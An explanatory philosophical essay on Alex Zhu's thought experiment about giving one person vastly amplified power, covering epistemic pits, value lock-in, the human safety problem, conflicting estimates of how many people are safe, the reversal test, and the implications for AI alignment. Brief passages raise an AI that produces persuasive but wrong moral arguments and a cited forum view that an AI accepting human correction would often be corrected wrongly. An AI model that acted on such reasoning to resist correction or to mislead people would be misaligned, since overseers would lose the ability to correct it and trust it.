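# Who Could Safely Be Given Vastly Greater Power, and Whether It Can Be Tested in Advance

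## The question and the terms it needs

Moral and political philosophers have long asked who could safely hold more power than everyone else combined, and people who work on AI safety have recently taken up the question again. In 2018, Alex Zhu, who writes online as zhukeepa, posed a deliberately extreme version in which whoever presses a button names one person, who then becomes a quadrillion times more powerful. Zhu invited readers to imagine naming various people. He thought some would be catastrophic choices and others might be all right. It struck him that even the catastrophic choices were human beings, raised in human societies, who almost certainly care how things go for humanity.

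The button's effect is called amplification. It makes a person vastly more powerful through some mix of faster thought, higher intelligence and greater resources. Zhu does not specify the mix, only that it is enough for the person to easily overpower the rest of the world. He also does not say whether the change happens all at once, whether the person has any company afterwards, or whether anyone warns them first.

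These gaps matter because each ingredient can go wrong in its own way. A person who only thinks 10<sup>15</sup> times faster lives through about 32 million years for every second on the clock, so they would wait millions of years for a friend to answer a simple question. One early reply to Zhu was that anybody would go mad from the solitude, and even someone who stayed sane would have all that time to talk themselves into something with nobody there to object. Higher intelligence alone does not isolate a person like this, but it does not guarantee good judgement either. A brilliant man with a false theory of history can invent defences of it that nobody around him can answer. A person who gains only resources keeps an ordinary mind and its blind spots. Someone who wants to end malaria could release an engineered organism across three continents next week and learn about the side effects when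 nobody can call it back.

### Reflective competence, and what it is for

Zhu gives two reasons to be uneasy about amplifying anyone at all. First, the person might reach a critically wrong conclusion and then take an enormous or infinite time to give it up. He calls such a conclusion an epistemic pit. Second, the person might do something terrible and irreversible, perhaps without knowing it. His examples include committing genocide, reorganising society so that it can never leave an epistemic pit, and building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) without appreciating the risks. He thinks the last is the most disastrous of the three and the least obviously disastrous.

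An irreversible catastrophe is an outcome, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, that destroys most of what could have been valuable and that nobody can undo. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes so firmly fixed that nobody can correct it later. It need not kill anyone, and the values may even be fairly decent, but any mistakes in them become permanent. Lock-in is also why epistemic pits are so dangerous in a powerful person. Given enough time, the person might escape the pit, but if they have already rebuilt every school and law around the wrong conclusion, it may be too late to undo the damage.

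Humanity as a whole has not obviously fallen into a permanent pit. Zhu argues that this is because no single ideology has ever clearly dominated the world, so people keep running into others who disagree and whom they cannot ignore. Someone with indefinite and decisive power has much less reason to listen to people who disagree.

Zhu's readers quickly noticed a problem with the idea of an epistemic pit. From the inside, a pit looks just like a correct conclusion that has survived many bad counterarguments. A traveller who went back to 1600 to argue that slavery is wrong would have met people as sure of themselves as he was. Proof that later generations agreed with him might only have persuaded them that later generations were degenerate. The reply was that we lack sound principles for telling a pit from a correct conclusion. That seems right, but it leaves the term harder to apply than to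 define.

Another reader objected that slavery is a bad example of a pit, because a pit is supposed to be an error about what is true and the error in slavery is moral. That distinction may hold for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, but it is blurry for actual people. Someone who learns to read the fear in a slave's face has learned a fact, and may behave differently because of it. It therefore makes sense to let the term cover moral conclusions as well as factual ones, though this makes it somewhat vague.

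Reflective competence is the ability and the will to reach true beliefs, revise one's values well and avoid irreversible mistakes. Zhu calls it "metaphilosophical competence". He conceded an early objection that this name is misleading, since metaphilosophy is normally the study of what philosophy is and how people do it, and he meant a blend of rationality and skill at philosophy. He still suspected that these abilities are linked, so that enough of any one brings enough of the rest.

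There are fairly good counterexamples to that. A person might discover a method for solving philosophical problems but be unable to carry it out efficiently. Another might work out what it is rational to do but have no motivation to do it, like a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker. The definition therefore needs the will as well as the ability.

Zhu sets a high standard for competence, under which a competent person works out fairly quickly how to arrive at true beliefs and prioritizes doing so. They understand how hard it is to avoid disaster amid so much uncertainty, and they actually do good, unlike the many people who only persuade themselves that they do. Zhu also considers a lower standard, under which it may be enough to know that one is not ready and to use the new power at first only to become more competent. He is unsure that this makes sense. It works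 if becoming competent takes a few seconds, but if it takes years in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the person will have to act in the meantime, and one of those hurried acts may be irreversible.

### Why having human values is not enough

Zhu argues that a person who wants roughly what other people want may not use enormous power to bring it about. His main reason, which follows from the definitions above, is that caring about humanity's future does not supply the judgement needed to protect it. A well-meaning person with that much power could act on a false belief and do damage that nobody can repair.

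Describing values as "human" also tells us little more than that humans hold them and that they concern other humans. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call "human values" a flexible expression whose meaning writers often leave to intuition, and they point out that some human beings are sociopaths and sadists. The problem extends beyond such people. A tenth-century monk who cared about the future of humanity might have hoped that judgement day would come soon, and a warlord might have hoped that his tribe would conquer its neighbours.

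A critic of the thought experiment argued that it conflates two worries, that the person has bad values and that the person makes bad decisions. Amplification might well improve the decisions without changing the values. Zhu answered that the two are hard to separate because values often grow out of habits of decision. For example, a man might be selfish because he thinks everyone else is. He treats people accordingly, they respond in kind, and his belief looks confirmed. If he understood this loop, he might try being generous, find that others were generous in return, and stop being selfish. Zhu expects amplification to improve people's decisions a good deal, but in most cases not enough, and he particularly doubts that someone who believes their values are fixed would ever try such an experiment. His account is plausible for some selfish people but less so for the sadist, who may already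 understand other people perfectly well.

The human safety problem is the claim that no human is safe, where a safe human is one whose absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years on philosophy and AI, wrote of "human safety problems" in the plural, and the singular has come to mean this claim. *Human-AI Safety*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists two of his posts from December 2018. A wiki page, *Human safety problem*, quotes a comparison of the human being to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, is confused about its own goals, and has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

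Engineers call the danger distributional shift, a move to circumstances unlike those in which a mind formed its judgements, where those judgements may fail. A person develops a sense of fairness among people who can answer back, which nobody can do to someone with absolute power. Dai suggested that an idealised human might be safer than an actual one. He imagined a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person does, living with company in familiar and supportive virtual surroundings. The copy would not undergo the shift, and nobody could reach it to manipulate it.

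A related term is extremal Goodhart, the tendency of two measures that agree in ordinary cases to diverge when somebody pushes one of them to an extreme. The number of patients a hospital discharges usually tracks the number who recover, but a manager who cares only about discharges will send dying patients home. The fear about amplification is that a person's stated ideals may similarly match what is actually good in ordinary cases, but diverge from it when the person pursues them with vastly greater power.

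This low view of human competence is still held. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a forum post from December 2025, rates humans as rather low in both strategic and philosophical competence. It concludes that an AI that accepted human correction would often be corrected by people who are wrong about very important matters. Like Zhu's remarks, this is a thoughtful observer's judgement, not a measurement.

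### Catastrophe by whose standards?

A ruler might want a permanent authoritarian state with himself at its head. If someone presses the button and names him, he gets what he wants. By humanity's standards this is an irreversible catastrophe, since everybody else lives under a regime they cannot change or leave.

Whether the authoritarian state is a catastrophe by the ruler's own standards depends on his values on reflection, meaning what he would value after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. If he would still want the state, nothing has gone wrong from his point of view, and making him wiser would not have helped anyone else. But his wish for control may have come from a fear of rivals, and without that fear and with time to think, he would have preferred to live among free people. In that case he has failed by his own standards too, though he will probably never notice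 and would say that all is well if asked. This second possibility is one reason Zhu thinks amplification could be a disaster even for the person amplified.

Reflective competence protects a person against the second kind of failure but does not guarantee protection against the first. A being can have good reason to want reflective competence without being friendly to humanity. Zhu remarks that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips, and was about to build a stronger successor, would want that successor to be competent in his sense.

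Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what counts as good conditions for reflection. On a strict reading, the person must first escape every epistemic pit and then think for a long time specifically to find out what they value. On a looser reading, their values on reflection are more or less whatever they settle on after learning and thinking more. People who use the looser reading think an amplified person would likely reach his values on reflection. Zhu uses the strict reading and is much less hopeful. His example is a religious believer who relies on consistency and sound argument in daily life. Zhu thinks this person's values on reflection include having true beliefs and therefore lead to atheism, but he would not trust the believer to reach that conclusion. A believer could describe the same case with the atheist as the one in the pit. The strict reading has the advantage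 of allowing that a person's conclusions could be mistaken, but applying it requires a prior opinion about which conclusions are mistaken.

It is also hard to tell a person who is mistaken about what they value from one who simply values something else. Zhu's examples of people who clearly fall short are an angsty teenager, who might kill everyone, and a naive follower of negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. Suppose the teenager says he wants everyone dead, but wants it only on condition that the moon is made of green cheese, and never checks. He is making an ordinary mistake. Real cases are usually less clear. One test is whether somebody can talk him out of it, but a good enough persuader can talk people into many things, so success may be better evidence of the persuader's skill than of the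 teenager's mistake. Another test is whether he would regret it later, but a mind that had rewritten itself to want only paperclips would not regret the rewriting.

### The ring of Gyges

Book II of *The Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice, contains an older version of the question. Glaucon tells of a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning its setting inwards makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He claims that nobody has "such an iron nature that he would stand fast in justice", and that both men would behave alike. On this account, people are just because they fear what happens to them otherwise. Socrates eventually answers that a man who abuses the ring becomes a slave to his appetites,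 and that one who declines to use it is happier because he stays in command of himself.

The ring gives its wearer much less power than the button would. It removes the risk of punishment but leaves the wearer's mind unchanged, and other people still have armies. Glaucon therefore worries about whether a just man would still want to be just. Zhu's worry applies even if he would, because a perfectly just person can still be wrong about something that matters. Glaucon also doesn't prove that everyone would give way. He asks his listeners to agree that they would, and Socrates disputes whether giving way would do them any good.

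### Why the evidence is indirect

No one has ever come close to gaining total control over humanity, but no one has ever had the means to do so, so we can't tell from history what people would do with them. Some writers still find the history reassuring. They also argue that very few people with such control would choose human extinction, since it would kill their own families and leave nobody to admire them. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't apply to tyranny.

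That leaves evidence from people with less power, or from people imagining more. Thought experiments and stated estimates show what thoughtful people expect to happen. Value theorists can work out what someone with unlimited means would do if they followed a given set of values exactly. Psychologists have given volunteers a little power in laboratories, and historians have studied rulers who had a great deal, though all of them still needed soldiers and officials to obey them. Other experiments test whether people judge moral questions better after reflection, but over much shorter periods than an amplified mind would have. Psychological tests measure wisdom, reasoning and the dark traits (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism), but only in people as they are now, before any amplification. Proposed trials before amplification would come closest to the real case, because they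 could in principle raise a person's power one step at a time and stop if something went wrong.

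## How many people could safely be amplified: the estimates and the reasons for them

Zhu asked his readers how many people they would trust with the button. His own guess was that fewer than 100 people alive would have a better than 50% chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe after amplification. He had not spent long on the question, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if the number were below ten, or zero. He described all of these intuitions as weakly held.

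About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so the guess allows for roughly one suitable person in a country the size of Germany. The bar is also low, since someone who barely clears it would still permanently ruin the world almost half the time. Zhu thinks hardly anybody would do even that well. But he might feel comfortable amplifying the most competent person alive if humanity first got much better at philosophical reasoning, though perhaps not anyone whose mind still ran on a biological brain. He would also be glad to amplify someone if humanity were clearly about to destroy itself anyway.

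### Zero, 100 or 76 million

Two readers answered zero, for different reasons. One was the reader who expected solitude to drive everybody mad. This reader also estimated that perhaps 90% of adults would be good at achieving their goals if something guaranteed that they stayed sane and if amplification made them more intelligent, not only faster. But those goals might include ruling forever, and the reader did not claim to know whether amplified people would eventually settle on anything the rest of us would like better.

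The other reader who said zero doubted that any human brain would be safe at that scale, because brains lack robustness to relative scale. A system with this robustness keeps working when one of its parts becomes much stronger than the others, and a human mind might not. Most people are a little better at making excuses than at noticing them, which does limited damage because they aren't brilliant at either. If the excuses improved a billionfold and the noticing only a millionfold, the person could justify anything to themselves. This is a serious worry if amplification is uneven, and Zhu's description doesn't rule that out.

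Another reader declined to name a number because it depends on the details of the button. The reader's half-joking examples were whether the person gets a five-minute lecture on the dangers of value lock-in, and whether the control for finding out what they would think after more reflection is easier to see than the control for turning everything into their favourite thing. A fairly ordinary person with a good set-up might do better than a wise person with a bad one, in which case there is no fixed number of safe people.

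The highest estimate of how many people are safe to amplify came from a critic, apparently Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued with Zhu about competence elsewhere under his own name. He thought more than 1% of people would use the power to let the world go on deliberating much as it does today, and he concluded that at least that many must be safe.

| Answer | Number of people | What the number counts |
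|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 0 | People who would stay sane, or whose brains would still work properly |
| Zhu | Under 100 | People with a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe |
| The critic | More than 76 million | People who would let the world go on deliberating as it does now |

The critic's number is at least 760,000 times Zhu's. Forecasters often disagree about rare events by a factor of ten or a hundred, but this disagreement is of a different kind, and more careful guessing would probably not resolve it.

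The estimates differ partly because Zhu and the critic were counting different things. Suppose the world, left alone, has a 60% chance of ending in irreversible catastrophe. A woman receives the power, does nothing with it, and gives it up a week later. The chance of catastrophe is still 60%, so she fails Zhu's test even though she has done no harm. The critic would count her as safe. Zhu said he was pessimistic about where the world was heading, so somebody like her could well fail his test in practice.

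This doesn't explain the whole gap. The critic expected many amplified people to make easy, safe improvements such as preventing a nuclear war, while Zhu expected nearly everybody to make things worse. Neither had any data, and the people who answered were a handful of forum readers interested in AI safety, so their reasons are more useful than their numbers.

### The critic's argument

The critic first asked what Zhu was comparing an amplified person with. He argued that nobody should expect such a person to be perfect, since the world without them is dangerous too. He asked whether giving great power to the hundredth-best person would be much worse than carrying on as we are, and if so, why.

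Zhu conceded this almost entirely. If about 100 people passed his bar, he thought empowering the hundredth would probably be better than the status quo. His only reason for hesitating was that philosophy would improve in the meantime, so whoever eventually received the power would start out more competent. When the critic asked about the thousandth person, Zhu answered that empowering them would leave the world in a catastrophic epistemic pit.

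These two answers are hard to reconcile. Among 7.6 billion people, the hundredth and the thousandth most competent are both extraordinary, and it would be surprising if one improved on the present world while the other ruined it. If 100 was only a rough guess and the odds get worse gradually down the list, as Zhu could reply, then the thousandth person should be only slightly worse than the hundredth, and probably still better than the status quo.

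The critic then asked what is so good about the status quo. If ordinary society can be trusted to correct its mistakes and a powerful individual can't, something about ordinary society must explain the difference. He suggested three possible explanations. Perhaps people rarely come up with better ideas but can recognise them, so a large and varied population is enough. Perhaps people can't even recognise better ideas, but those ideas win out in the long run because they spread more easily or the people who hold them are more successful. Or perhaps old people never change their minds, and progress depends on replacing them with young people who start with fewer preconceptions.

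An amplified person could copy any of these arrangements. They could create a great many people to come up with ideas, let people who disagree compete and then accept whichever view won, or bring up a new generation in safe and supportive conditions and hand over power to it. The critic thought that more than 10% of people would both accept one of these accounts of progress and act on it. He also pointed out that someone who respected business as usual would not need any special philosophical ability, because they would only have to abdicate or use the power narrowly to prevent disasters.

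He also thought Zhu was inconsistent about confidence. The claim that ordinary society reliably reaches good answers is itself a large philosophical one, and it would be odd to feel sure of it while trusting almost nobody to reach other philosophical conclusions.

The last step in the argument is that an amplified person would face less pressure than we do. The critic would normally worry that people who thought for a very long time would drift towards whatever ideas spread best, true or not, but he expected this to be less of a problem for someone with overwhelming power. Such a person has no election to win or rival to beat and can take as long as they like over a decision, so any serious mistake would be unforced. The critic readily accepted that many people would be hasty and careless, but he could not see why practically everybody would be.

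Christiano made a similar complaint about machines in an exchange in Zhu's *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*. Zhu expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would, by default, be seriously mistaken about what the right thing was. Christiano answered that avoiding the worst mistakes mostly takes simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources. For example, an AI might need incredible sophistication to work out which permanently binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that signing any of them is a big deal. He felt Zhu was imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb" in others. One could say the same about Zhu's amplified human, who can outthink the whole of humanity but never asks whether a decision can be undone.

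### Zhu's replies, and which steps survive

Zhu's main example was religious leaders. He thought that if any of them became massively more powerful, the whole world would probably stay religious forever. Religious leaders now have to deal with unbelievers, because unbelievers vote, trade and run other countries, but an amplified leader would not have to.

This is a good reply to part of the critic's argument. The leader might sincerely agree that open debate produces progress in medicine and engineering, but refuse to hold a debate about whether God exists because he thinks he already knows the answer. Or he might hold one and forbid certain conclusions. It also seems wrong to call this an unforced error. He believes he is saving billions of souls, and that the people who want him to keep an open mind are asking him to risk those souls.

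But the example supports a much weaker conclusion than Zhu's. Most people are not religious leaders, and many have no doctrine they would want to impose on anybody. A retired schoolteacher with vague opinions about politics and a dislike of fuss might be a very safe choice. To justify an estimate below 100, Zhu has to show that people like her would also be unsafe, for a different reason.

Zhu did suggest one. He thought that most people's ways of making decisions could be improved in subtle but important ways, that most people wouldn't discover these improvements even after amplification, and that the result would be catastrophic amounts of waste. So the schoolteacher might run a peaceful and comfortable world that never becomes nearly as good as it could have been. This would meet the definition of irreversible catastrophe if the loss were permanent and large enough. But it is much less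 bad than genocide, and many of the people who would call the schoolteacher safe would still do so after hearing about it. Zhu's number is small partly because he counts outcomes like this as catastrophes.

Zhu also doubted that the five-minute lecture would help. He said people had already tried short lectures on the dangers of building superintelligence, without much effect. He expected that most people who used the control that shows them what they would think after reflection would get stuck in mistaken beliefs without realising it.

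The comparison with lectures on superintelligence is not very convincing, because an engineer who hears one still has a salary, an employer and competitors who will build superintelligence if he doesn't. The amplified person has none of these, and would lose almost nothing by following the advice to wait. Zhu is more persuasive about the pit. A warning against locking in mistaken values is useful to somebody who suspects that their values might be mistaken, but somebody who is certain may want to lock theirs in quickly, before a person they consider less enlightened can do the same.

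The weakest step in the critic's own argument is the claim that a powerful person can copy whatever makes ordinary society work. Such a person can copy most of it, and can fill the world with clever people who disagree, but those people can disagree only because the ruler allows it. An ordinary government that ignores its critics may lose money, allies or the next election, whereas an amplified ruler who loses an argument can overrule the winner, and everyone knows this. One reader added that ordinary philosophical progress at least has a record of working, although slowly and with reversals, while nobody has tried the alternative.

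Abdication avoids this difficulty, because someone who truly gives up the power no longer has a veto. The critic's argument is therefore strongest when it relies on people who would give the power back, either immediately or after using it once to remove some obvious danger. More than 1% of people might well do this. A great many would say today that they would. Whether they still would once they had the power, and could apparently end every disease and war in the world, is an empirical question that neither the critic nor Zhu could answer by introspection.

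The comparison with the status quo stands, since Zhu himself accepts it. By that comparison, a figure below 100 looks much too low, because it requires almost every cautious and modest person on Earth to do worse than a world that Zhu already considers to be in serious trouble. The critic's 1% is easier to believe but has no better evidence behind it, and it leaves out the possibility that even cautious people's values would diverge from everyone else's under such power. The 1% is a minimum, but taken at face value it means that pressing the button for a random person could go wrong 99 times out of 100. Even on the optimistic view, somebody would still have to identify the safe people, and as another reader pointed out, recognising competence in others may take a good deal of competence.

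### The reversal test

Much of this debate involves a suspicion that people who fear amplification are just attached to the world they know. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check for this attachment. They were writing about safe, affordable ways to make people in general more intelligent, such as genetic engineering. They suspected that much of the opposition came from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

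Bostrom and Ord describe a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable kind. Bostrom and Ord admit that it is hard to prove that any particular preference is irrational, but most of these people seem to have preferred whatever they were used to.

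The reversal test is a way to check for status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few of the possible levels can have this property, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours did. They therefore need to explain why it does, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

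Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably made the human heart close to the best size for the body. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though metric ones are better, since switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord argue that reasons like these don't justify keeping human intelligence at its current level. Evolution selected for reproduction on the savanna, not for a good life in a modern city, and the benefits of cleverer people would outlast the difficulty of adjusting to them.

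Applied to amplification, the test poses some challenge to people who worry about greater ability. Few people would want presidents and generals to be slightly less intelligent. Anyone who also thinks it would be bad if they were slightly more intelligent should be able to explain why their current level is better than either.

Most people who fear Zhu's button, however, fear one person having so much more power than everyone else. Many of them would say it would be good to make power a little less concentrated than it is today, because they think it is already too concentrated. The reversal test doesn't count against that position, because it applies only to people who object to a change in both directions.

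Bostrom and Ord also note that their test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. If someone thinks the ideal amount of power for one person is between what people have now and a quadrillion times as much, they are hardly relying on a suspicious coincidence.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test, which begins with a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. Scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises people's intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would want to add more poison to prevent this. If people would welcome the extra intelligence in this case, it is hard to see why they should have rejected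 it as a deliberate improvement.

In a rough equivalent for amplification, a reasonably decent person has held overwhelming power for many years, the power is about to wear off, and everybody else must decide whether to try to restore it. A few people might want to, particularly if the ruler had been preventing a war. But many would probably be relieved that it was ending, even if they had no complaints about how the ruler behaved. So the story that makes higher intelligence look attractive does not do the same for absolute power.

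Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty is a reason to refuse a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could easily imagine things going wrong but could not have imagined literature or music. A cleverer population might also be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters, so refusing enhancement has its own risks.

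These are good points about amplification as well, but irreversibility weakens them. The tribe can decide against greater intelligence this year and change its mind next year, but it can't undo giving absolute power to a member who turns out to be a tyrant. Waiting is therefore valuable as long as the tribe is likely to survive the wait. Zhu's willingness to press the button when humanity is about to destroy itself fits this reasoning. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the next century would be without amplification, and how dangerous a particular person would be if amplified.

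### Amplifying many people

Amplifying many people instead of one might reduce the danger, because they could argue with each other and catch each other's mistakes. But each of them could also do something terrible.

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of scientific knowledge, which would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more and more people. Even a few people could do great harm with them. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, a population of 7.6 billion would include about 7,600 such people. Nearly all of them currently lack the means. Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement, because making them cleverer without it could make the world more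 dangerous. By moral enhancement they meant strengthening motives such as altruism and the sense of justice, perhaps by biological methods.

John Harris, a philosopher who defends human enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that we need all the intelligence we can get to deal with the threats we already face, so it would be a mistake to delay cognitive enhancement until somebody finds a way to improve people's motives. He also thought that a lot of wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other races. He therefore considered education and clearer thinking to be forms of moral enhancement that we already have. Finally, he objected to any treatment that would make people incapable of choosing to do wrong, because he thought it would take away their freedom and leave nothing admirable in their doing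 right.

Harris is probably right that better reasoning would improve many people, including Zhu's selfish man. But Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on the few people who understand perfectly well what they are doing, and it would hold even if enhancement made the other 99.9999% kinder. Harris's point about existing threats is a stronger objection. Bostrom and Ord say much the same when they consider the worry that cleverer people will invent more destructive weapons. Greater intelligence adds some risks and removes others, and one has to count both. Whether total risk rises or falls depends largely on whether defences can keep pace with attacks, and defenders would have to stop every attack if a single success were enough to end civilisation.

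Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that 100 people receive great power, that each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. Each person avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99, so the probability that all of them do is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

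If each person has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, a group of 69 has about an even chance of avoiding one. To keep the total risk from 100 people to 1%, each would need a risk of about one in 10,000. Zhu's standard is far too weak for a group. If two people each have a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, both avoid it only a quarter of the time, and seven such people all avoid it less than 1% of the time.

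The 63% depends on two assumptions that may well be false. One is that each person's chance of going wrong is independent of the others'. If all 100 people had the same blind spot and would go wrong in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk would be close to 1%. Choosing very similar people could therefore lower the total risk, but they would be no use at catching each other's mistakes, which was the reason for having more than one person.

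The other assumption is that a single failure is enough. This fits the world that Persson and Savulescu describe, where one person with a laboratory can start a plague that nobody can stop. It fits Zhu's button less well, because a hundred people can't each overpower everybody else, and the other 99 might stop one who tried to become a dictator. But they would also have to worry about each other. The critic was optimistic about a single amplified person partly because nobody would be hurrying them. A person with 99 equally powerful rivals can't safely spend a thousand years reflecting, and will make some errors because of that pressure.

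### Why the answer matters for AI alignment

Zhu suspected that people's answers to his question would largely explain how hopeful they were about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what we would want them to pursue. If many people could safely become vastly more powerful, then an AI that had learned human values and ways of thinking probably could too, and ordinary machine learning might be enough to build one. If almost nobody could, such an AI would inherit our defects, and researchers would first have to work out what good reasoning is. Zhu sees agent foundations, a research programme that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making mathematically, as an attempt to do this. The question also matters for more specific plans. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a forum post, mentions an unnamed person who expects the first advanced AI, if it is aligned, to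 quickly make it possible to upload human minds and then to defer to the uploads on philosophical questions, which is a good plan only if the uploads are good at philosophy. One of Zhu's readers doubted that the two issues are as closely connected as Zhu thought. We judge amplified humans by what we know about human psychology, and an AI's psychology may be very different, so someone could reasonably trust a powerful person but not a powerful machine, or the reverse.

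## Whether small differences in values become large ones

Even the most cautious and modest person has slightly different values from everybody else. This rarely matters much in ordinary life, because most people have little power to act on their values. Several writers on AI safety have argued that the same differences would become enormous in somebody who controlled everything, so that a decent person could ruin the future without doing anything that looked like a crime. They warn that the person's judgement might fail in situations nobody has faced before, and that the person's values might lead to a terrible world even if applied faultlessly.

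### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai based his 2018 claim about human safety on a comparison with machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following written rules. A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs of farms may fail to recognise one on a beach. Engineers can also alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and a program will confidently label it a gibbon. Dai saw no reason to think that human value judgements were free of similar faults, and someone with vast new power would soon undergo a distributional shift too, facing situations unlike those that had shaped their judgement.

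He listed several ways even a helpful AI could bring this about. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer them pleasures that part of the mind can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. It might also sincerely try to help and come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An amplified person could do all of these things to himself.

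One researcher asked what the comparison added to the familiar fact that people sometimes behave badly. Dai answered that it had changed his idea of how often they would do so. He used to think of human failures as like software bugs, which turn up in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it.

Another researcher thought the comparison was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has worked well in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas the doctored photographs are almost identical to ones the program gets right. Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually lead people to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly company, but perhaps only the few who are especially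 good at it. He also expected some bad arguments to fool people who reason explicitly, much as doctored photographs fool a program.

The historical record supports the second researcher up to a point. Humans went from hunting on the savanna to running hospitals and courts, and they revised many of their moral views as they did. But those revisions took thousands of years and many people who disagreed with each other, and an amplified person might have neither.

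It is also hard to say what Dai's claim means. A program that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the photograph shows a panda, but it is much less clear what would make a value judgement wrong. One reader asked how a person's values could fail to match themselves. The natural answer is that a judgement is wrong if the person would reject it on reflection, but that standard works only if reflection can be trusted.

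### Instinct against reflection

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, thought that reflection was the unsafe part, because it can lead people almost anywhere, and that basic instincts were the safety check. His example was somebody whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels in his gut that killing so many people is wrong.

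Dai replied with a thought experiment. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, and does that still help if you never plan to resume it? Does it matter if you could recreate the same creatures whenever you liked, or if other copies of the game will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy forever? Do you owe the creatures happier lives than they would otherwise have? Few people have a gut feeling about all of these questions, and those who do have little reason to trust it. Leaving the game on isn't necessarily the safe choice either, since it may waste resources that could have created something more valuable.

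Another reader tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is to destroy something unique irreversibly. On this view, switching the game off is wrong unless it is saved first and somebody might resume it, and spare copies are expendable. Dai then imagined two creatures living in separate computers, the first of which can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. In one version, the first creature has never had access to anything the other knows, so Aaronson's principle implies that it loses nothing and should go ahead. In a second version, it can read the other's experiences, which consist of terrible suffering with no end in sight, and the principle implies that it should keep the other alive for the sake of the record.

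The reader answered that he had never claimed the principle would work in every imaginable case, only that it made sense in many real ones. That answer is reasonable in ordinary life, but an amplified person may have to decide cases that his principles never covered.

Slepnev and Dai each picked an example that suited their side. Humans have killed whole classes of people many times, and horror at doing so is about as well tested as any moral feeling, but nobody has had to decide the fate of creatures who live in a game. So instinct would probably restrain an amplified person well from a familiar kind of atrocity, but poorly from a new kind.

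Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. When they disagree, people feel confused and may stop to think. He thought this can fail if both are wrong in the same direction, as often happens when people reason their way to what they already wanted, or if someone feels so certain of one that they override the other. The safe course is also not obvious for someone who has noticed that they are confused about their own values, particularly if they have to act soon.

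### A brain that runs for a billion years

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave another version of the human safety problem in 2019. He mentioned a simple argument based on the corrupting effect of power and on how much of morality is signalling to others, but he thought a subtler argument was stronger. We usually describe people as more or less rational agents who pursue their values. This description fails in extreme cases such as addiction and bizarre moral dilemmas, which suggests that people's values are somewhat incoherent to begin with. Running his own brain for a billion years would be another extreme case, and Ngo thought it very likely that his values would end up radically different, in a way he would not have endorsed at the start.

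If Zhu's quadrillion applied to speed of thought alone, a billion years would take about 32 seconds.

Ngo was unsure how much change in values we should be happy with, so he asked only that they remain broadly acceptable. He wasn't confident that people would avoid drifting into clearly unacceptable values, such as wanting their enemies to suffer as much as possible. He also doubted that a group would be much safer over millennia. A committee is less erratic than any one of its members, but he thought even democracy was unlikely to last that long. He credited Zhu with suggesting that a person and a civilisation face roughly the same problem, since both consist of parts that often want different things.

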